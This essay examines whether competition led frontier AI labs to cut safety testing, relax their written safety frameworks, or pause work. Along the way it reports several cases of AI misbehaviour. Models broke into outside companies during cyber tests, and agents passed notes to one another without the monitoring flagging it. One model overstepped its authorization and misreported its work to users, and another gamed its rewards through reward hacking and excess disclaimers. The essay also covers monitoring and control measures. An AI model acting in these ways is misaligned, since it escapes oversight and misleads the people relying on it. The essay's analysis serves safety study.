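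Meta changed its risk reviews over the same months. For years, human reviewers had to check new features for harm to privacy, children or public debate before release. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision and a list of requirements. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated ones. But according to the documents, it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety.

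Automating the reviews moves decisions down to product teams, which describe their own products and often get permission without speaking to anyone. This counts against the prediction that pressure concentrates control. It gives some support to the prediction that pressure narrows information, since a questionnaire only collects answers to questions someone thought to ask. But most of the reviews concern features of apps like Instagram, so they are weak evidence about how Meta tests its most capable models.

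In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta employees describe "skeleton teams" and AI moderation systems that misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English. One employee tried to raise a problem with several teams and found that they no longer existed. Meta responds that in its latest tests, the newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be right, because an automated system can be more accurate on average while the company loses the people who would have noticed an unusual problem.

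In 2026 Meta went further with a reorganization called Project OT. It considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and giving their work to AI agents, according to Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*. It then canceled the second round of layoffs because the agents did worse than expected. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), which draws on internal documents, also describes a rebellion by employees. A rigid company would have carried on, but within four months Meta reversed a plan closely tied to its chief executive. The agents' results may have influenced that decision more than the employees' objections did.

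Meta's safety teams began shrinking before any of these threats. The company disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and its Responsible AI team a year after the release. Zuckerberg had also been cutting management layers since early 2023 to save money, which would centralize decisions regardless of what competitors did.

### xAI had no habit to lose

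Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible, though they worked for competitors. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card and a safety framework on August 20.

This episode is poor evidence for threat rigidity, even if xAI's practices were unsafe, because it doesn't show the lab testing or disclosing less than before. xAI entered the market late, in 2023, and had been trying to catch up ever since, so there is no calm period to compare with. It had published no model card for the previous model, Grok 3, either. If anything, it became more open under pressure, although that pressure came from critics and from its commitments to governments.

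### Closed teams and new committees

Several labs have closed or broken up safety teams since 2022. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team broke up ten months later, when its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI dissolved another team, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for such systems. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up the group that reviewed Bard.

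A list of team closures is a biased measure because reporters cover closures more often than hiring. Companies also rename and merge teams as they grow. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has since grown to several thousand. A safety group that reported directly to the chief executive when a company was small may end up several layers down once it is large. Its staff would lose influence, which would match the control prediction, but growth alone could explain the loss. Moving safety staff into product teams might even help if they hear about plans earlier.

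The closures would support the theory only if they clustered after threats, and they don't obviously do so. OpenAI's team on smarter-than-human AI broke up the week GPT-4o came out, and Leike said he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders for months before that.

OpenAI's formal rules moved away from concentrated control after GPT-4o. In September 2024 it made its board's safety committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay a launch. Altman left the committee. A new veto at a lab under pressure is close to the evidence that would refute the prediction that pressure concentrates control. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the committee has used its veto, and a formal power is weaker evidence than one that has been used to stop something.

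OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely, but in June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, it began with a small group of partners. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). This moved some control outside the company. Threat rigidity theory concerns what an organization does to itself, so the case is evidence neither for nor against it, but a study of who approves releases would have to include government officials as well as executives.

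The prediction that pressure concentrates control has modest support from Google in 2023 and from Wang's memo at Meta, but little from OpenAI. A real test would need records of who attends launch meetings, which no lab publishes.

### What happens to people who object

Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is the best-known case of a senior safety researcher giving up on being heard. A year later, Windows Central treated the Financial Times' report on testing as confirmation of his complaint. But Leike had argued with OpenAI's leaders for months, so they had heard his objections and disagreed. Incentives can explain that disagreement over priorities without threat rigidity.

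OpenAI's exit agreements are better evidence of suppressed dissent. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and released former employees from the promise. Employees who expect such terms may be careful about what they write down while they still work there, much as Nokia's middle managers kept bad news to themselves. But the terms existed before the rush to launch GPT-4o, so that launch didn't cause them.

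By 2026, a senior person at OpenAI could call for caution in public. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), the company described over the Labor Day weekend how AI agents were speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of that acceleration. He urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. He was still chief scientist a month later. But he published the essay only days after the launch of Astra, when OpenAI was ahead and Altman was making similar suggestions, so the episode is little evidence of how the company would treat a junior tester who wanted to stop a launch that Altman supported.

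Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered an outside critic at length that October. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had listed nine of the company's actions that seemed to contradict its warnings (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). One was a letter to Congress in which the company blamed Claude's break-ins at other companies mainly on a misconfigured test. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and two other items better, and defended the rest. However, this criticism came after the decisions had been made, when it is easier to listen to than beforehand.

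### What labs publish, and when

System cards give the only regular public record of testing. The delays below come from the companies' own launch and publication dates.

| Model | Launch | Delay before the card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | None |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | None |

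OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the code red and its card was not late, which counts against the idea that pressure delayed cards. The longest delay followed a launch when OpenAI was probably ahead. Google explained its delay by calling the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although anyone could use the model. A late card also doesn't prove that testing was late, because the company may have had the results on launch day and not written them up.

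The broadest measure of openness is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the models' effects. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. Meta fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and xAI's 2025 score of 14 was among the lowest.

The recent fall is large, but the researchers changed many of the questions for 2025, and part of the fall may have come from the new questions being harder. The index also includes companies well behind the frontier, and the average rose between 2023 and 2024, when competition was already intense. The main limitation is that the index measures what companies tell outsiders. A lab can become more secretive to keep rivals from copying it while its own leaders become better informed.

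### More outsiders, more redactions

The evidence from 2026 about what labs hear is better, because outside evaluators have described their access. It starts with accidents during cyber tests, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Claude models broke into three other companies. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).

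A missed warning of that sort resembles NASA's eroded O-rings, but nothing links it to competition with a rival. Labs usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards for these tests to learn what it can do without them. Overconfidence could also explain why nobody looked harder. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study of insurance for AI companies, lists overconfidence as one of the distortions of a young industry with many startups, separate from the race for market share. Leaders who think an accident is unlikely will gather little evidence about it even when they face no close competitor.

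After the accidents, both companies looked for more information. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced wider monitoring of its models' reasoning. In September it said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, pointed out that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. OpenAI brought assessors on site in November, which made the promise more concrete.

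Outside reviewers can improve what a company knows about itself even before they examine anything, as happened with Anthropic's search for break-ins. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, using AI agents because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, employees discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

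METR also corrected Anthropic's reasoning in its review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence on the risk from automated research inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of evidence that appeared later.

The next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that a gap in its misuse filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several other admissions, including that agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A company whose leaders wanted to avoid bad news would be unlikely to disclose all this. Some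 of Anthropic's information was getting worse for another reason. Its models had begun to score near the maximum on its best tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer show whether a new model was more dangerous than the last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is quick to get but hardly independent.

METR's October review of that report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), shows most clearly what an outsider could and could not verify. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the document. They could check whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence it presented, but could not inspect the systems behind that evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed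 nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone who had read only that version couldn't have known.

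METR's access had varied before this. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received an unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of it, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. xAI did not take part. METR reported few redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

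On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), but it can remove confidential information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

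METR was free to disclose that the redactions mattered and to disagree with the company. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public could see only part of METR's reasoning for this view.

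By Anthropic's own account, competition therefore limited what everyone else could check, though its decision-makers now hear more from people outside the company. The prediction that pressure narrows what labs test and hear has fairly good support on testing time, from OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. The events of 2026 count against it on outside scrutiny, unless Anthropic's leaders were more worried about their own accidents than about their rivals. In that case, the 1981 theory predicts looser control. The dates can't settle which threat mattered more, because METR got wider access after both Anthropic's disclosure of its first three break-ins on July 30 and OpenAI's release of Astra five weeks later.

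## Have labs relaxed their written safety rules because of rivals?

Labs have relaxed their written safety rules because of rivals. Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all added text to their safety frameworks that lets them consider competitors' safeguards in setting their own. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models it could not make safe enough, partly because other developers might not stop too. These changes concern what labs promise to do in future, and GovAI found that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards it already had.

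### What the frameworks allow

A new model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, the models of 2023, the lab's own previous model or whatever its competitors have released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), examined the safety frameworks that twelve companies and the Shanghai AI Lab had published by October 2025. At least six of the thirteen referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

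| Lab | Version | What the lab wrote about competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | It might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | It will adopt the strictest safeguards only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
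| OpenAI | December 2023 | Nothing |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on what other organizations adopt |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security |

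At first, Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to relax its rules if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, a rival only had to be close to one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. It said that if it relaxed its rules, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

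OpenAI set stricter conditions for weakening its safeguards. It has to rigorously confirm the rival's situation, judge that the change would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk", announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind's clause from February 2025 was the broadest. The company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It deleted that sentence in September. The narrower clause it kept is easier to defend, because stealing a model gains little when an equally capable one is publicly available. But DeepMind still said its security recommendations would be of limited use to society unless the whole field applied them.

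Under Meta's safety rules, a model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, if two equally dangerous models are on the market, neither is critical, because an attacker could use the other. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download. If Meta releases a downloadable model, Microsoft could therefore judge its own next model to be less risky.

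Four of these six companies wrote their clauses in February 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek's R1. A summit deadline explains that timing at least as well as a reaction to a new rival does, because companies had promised in Seoul the previous May to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit that February. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks and had no earlier version to relax. Anthropic had already broadened its clause three months before R1, and DeepMind removed its broadest sentence when competition was as intense as ever.

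### Three judgments a lab would have to get right

Suppose a lab wants to remove a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology because a rival's model answers them. According to Williams and colleagues, to justify this the lab has to show that the rival's model has crossed the same danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that removing the filter would not meaningfully increase total risk.

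Labs have trouble judging how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a lab may have to rely on system cards and press releases, which may describe different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. If the lab overestimates the rival's model, its own filter will seem pointless even though it is keeping a dangerous ability off the market. Labs can reduce this error by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

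Judging a rival's safeguards is harder still. Companies keep some of them secret, and outsiders can't discover all of them by questioning the model. A lab may also underestimate an unfamiliar technique. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's. They also warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and that competition could strengthen this bias.

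A lab could be right about both facts and still increase the total risk, and how it does so depends on the danger. For example, the lab's filter makes no difference to a terrorist seeking a biological weapon only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can be more harmful together.

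The harm from accidents depends partly on how many people use a model. Suppose a rival with 10 million users has weak protections for people who are thinking about suicide. If a lab with 100 million users copies those protections, eleven times as many people are exposed as before, even though the lab's model is no worse than the rival's.

The argument is weakest for models that might escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, a second with the same independent risk raises the total to almost 2%, and five such models bring it to about 4.9%. Escaped models might also help one another, which would raise the total further.

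The argument is strongest when the rival's model is well known, easy to use and free to download. An attacker can switch to it, and its developer can't recall it. But a rival that runs its model on its own computers could strengthen its safeguards at any time, leaving the lab that copied the old ones with the weakest safeguards of any lab. The European Union's code of practice for AI models seems to allow comparisons with open models when a company decides how to protect a model from theft. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows them for other safeguards.

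### How small increases add up

Even if every lab made these judgments perfectly, risk could still rise. Suppose each lab accepts up to 5% more risk than the riskiest comparable model already on the market. One lab releases a model with 5% more risk than its rival's, the rival then adds 5% to that, and so on. After 15 such releases, the risk has more than doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), although no lab approved an increase of more than 5%. If the labs had compared their models with those of 2023, they would have seen the total growing.

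Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It resembles NASA's gradual acceptance of damaged O-rings, except that each precedent can come from another company. They also describe a faster version, in which one developer abandons a safeguard and the rest follow to avoid a disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would prevent it from leading either kind of decline, but it could still weaken its safeguards after the rival did, as long as they remained slightly stronger.

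Other industries use marginal risk too, but rarely in this way. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which rules out repeated small increases in risk. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more people.

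Courts might also reject the labs' reasoning. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some legal systems would hold all of them liable. A lab that recognized a danger, installed a safeguard and then weakened it because of a rival could find it particularly hard to defend itself, because it could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

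### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and listed the safeguards required at each one. If a model was about to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company was supposed to pause. A clause about competitors appeared in a footnote.

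The new version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises at least its existing security protections, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, and now starts from weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

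Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to roughly double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Labs hide their best models, so Anthropic may rarely have that evidence. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them, but this promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that argument.

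Anthropic also promised that if any competitor had a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it would make a significant effort to match that safeguard, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so. A single competitor with a better safeguard can therefore be enough to raise Anthropic's standards.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a public list of safety goals on which it grades itself. By April 2026, it had reported meeting two of the goals, which were to launch ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.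 GovAI welcomed the extra openness but noted that Anthropic largely sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite besides competition. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not prove that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic considered defining them loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

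GovAI adds that the old rules discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into a very expensive pause.

On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one just as the company's models were approaching it, which looks bad. In Anthropic's defense, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had earlier promised to do for its stronger models.

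Anthropic left the promises about competitors in place through the July 2026 version. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. Although Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

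### The case for the change, and against it

The best argument for the change comes from Anthropic, which says that pausing alone could let less careful developers take the lead. In some of the race models, a firm that slows down alone can fall behind without much reducing the danger, which supports part of this argument.

GovAI also compares the change with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, with the consequences it feared. Or it could have kept the promise and used the footnote when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI's researchers preferred the change, in which Anthropic admitted in advance that it would probably not pause alone, though their first reaction to the rewrite had been rather negative. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic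 had basically given up on hard commitments, but thought it more honest to break them openly now than silently later.

Much depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the developers who would overtake it, and on how much it would lose by waiting. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of either question. Any lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. A pause might also lead other developers to slow down, or alarm a government into acting. GovAI considers this signal one of the main losses from the change, because a lab that calls the risk unacceptable in a report while defending a release will not attract as much attention as one that pauses. It also worries that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing anything in return.

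Critics also blame the labs for the conditions the labs describe as unavoidable. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that AI companies created the race themselves by stalling broad regulation for years, and that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than your competitors, but argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances. GovAI argues more mildly that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should support regulation more vigorously than it has.

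The broadest public attack came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI even as it warned that such AI could escape human control. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasted the company's safety branding with its conduct. One of the organizers' three charges was the dropped commitment to pause, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The others were that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

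The signatories are right about the pause, but they also wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The February rewrite wasn't quiet, since Anthropic announced it, published its reasons and said which parts of its plan had failed. The number of signatures is also weak evidence about the policy. The signatories include people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go faster, so they can't all think that Anthropic should have promised to pause. Some have ties to competitors, including a co-founder of xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised xAI on safety. The contradiction they describe is still real, because a company that considers a technology this dangerous does need a very good reason to build it.

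### Is this rigidity?

Rewriting a rule shows flexibility, whereas threat rigidity implies repetition and more formal procedures. Anthropic replaced lists of required controls, which it called "overly rigid", with arguments that its staff will assess case by case. It also introduced documents that no other lab was publishing. It spread control over decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk more widely by requiring its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve them.

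The incentive account fits better. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and gave up promises about future ones that would have been far more burdensome, especially if competitors did not have to adopt them. It also described the case against its decision in some detail, which would be difficult for leaders who had stopped taking in information. The published reasons may be tidier than the discussions behind them, but the pace of the work doesn't suggest panic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year, so it can't be explained by a single rival launch or by the Defense Department's move against the company that same month.

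One later change fits the prediction that the flow of information narrows under threat. Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were entitled to read the unredacted risk reports. Under the policy adopted that month, Anthropic promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Anthropic explained that the company had grown and that some of the information was highly sensitive. Both are ordinary reasons for secrecy, but fewer employees can now check the full evidence for mistakes.

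The rewrite could still be a sign of rigidity if Anthropic was falling back on an older habit of building and releasing models on schedule. GovAI's researchers had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the old promise never became a habit, and the new text describes what the company was going to do anyway. But to count as threat rigidity, the habit of releasing on schedule would have to grow stronger under threat, not just outlast the rule, and nothing in the frameworks establishes that it did. The old policy had also created a competing habit, since Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous questions in order to comply. If the company now began to miss its safety goals while launching on time, that would suggest the release habit was the stronger one, but the pause in November suggests the opposite.

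At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a clause about competitors lets the company act later, and a calm, calculating company would want to write it well in advance. A lab showing threat rigidity would have less reason to revise its framework at all. It would be more likely to leave the rules unchanged while its staff, under pressure, stopped following them.

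## When have labs slowed down despite competition?

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in safety tests. This is probably the clearest public example of a frontier lab giving up a nearly finished product for safety reasons despite strong competition. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some training that summer.

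### The model OpenAI canceled

OpenAI meant GPT-6.1 Astra to succeed GPT-6 Astra and to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The company built it to do harder tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on doing only what it was authorized to do and on how it reported its work to users.

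Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain also described what the company considered high levels of deception. The software developer Manton Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Jain said the model would push ahead with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These faults are worse in combination, because a user who gets a false account of what an agent did may never find out that it went too far.

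OpenAI was in a strong position at the time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and had matched human performance on ARC-AGI-3, an outside test of unfamiliar problems. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was attracting customers with its price and quality, and Reece expected the cancellation to disappoint some of the people who had switched.

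None of these accounts identifies who made the final decision, though both OpenAI's leaders and its board's safety committee had the power to delay the launch. Jain was fairly new to the top safety job. The previous head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was one of several senior safety staff who had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI chose to work on making its next models safer instead of repairing GPT-6.1 for release. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a better Astra. OpenAI lost whatever it had spent on training GPT-6.1, and it had no new flagship model to present at its developer conference the day after the announcement. It could probably manage without one, since it had promised more than 20 other launches there. Reece suspected that the company had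 timed the news to lower expectations.

### What paused in August?

OpenAI's own notes show that what was reported as having "paused training" in August 2026 was several separate decisions. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on August 28 after new security requirements were in place. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

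The break-in was the main trigger, but not the only one. According to a Chinese news report, 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, Altman said that no single event had been decisive, and that models were improving faster than researchers had expected while showing varying degrees of misalignment. Researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had suitable monitoring tools but had not used them on that test because it had underestimated the model.

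OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, though its executives did not estimate the total delay. The company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also described a shift of resources towards safety.

The changes also gave more people the power to stop work. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity themselves. This is the opposite of what the control prediction implies, although the threat here was the company's own accident.

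Anthropic also paused some training, though OpenAI seemed at first to be slowing down alone. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On August 31, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which a model trains, for several weeks. This was a narrower measure than OpenAI's, and given the dates, it had probably begun by the time of Anthropic's earlier statement. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms find it harder to hold back when they can't see whether a rival has slowed down, yet here both labs held back some training with little public sign that the other was doing the same.

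Anthropic paused training after its own models had broken into outside systems and the UK AI Security Institute had caught Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorized actions on the live internet. By the end of August, it had resumed most of the training, but some environments still needed human review.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic had made less visible interruptions earlier in the year. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, its staff noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by fooling the training process. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks with no mention of one. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from a version of the model that had not yet learned these behaviors.

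By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and put those back into use only after fixing them.

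That same month, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort that could override other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. This was probably a larger sacrifice than the three lost days of training, because it slowed work on the products Anthropic was selling.

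Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview off general sale because the model's skill at hacking made it dangerous. It gave access to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the model. In April the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic was therefore ahead of its rivals in at least this ability. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on risk.

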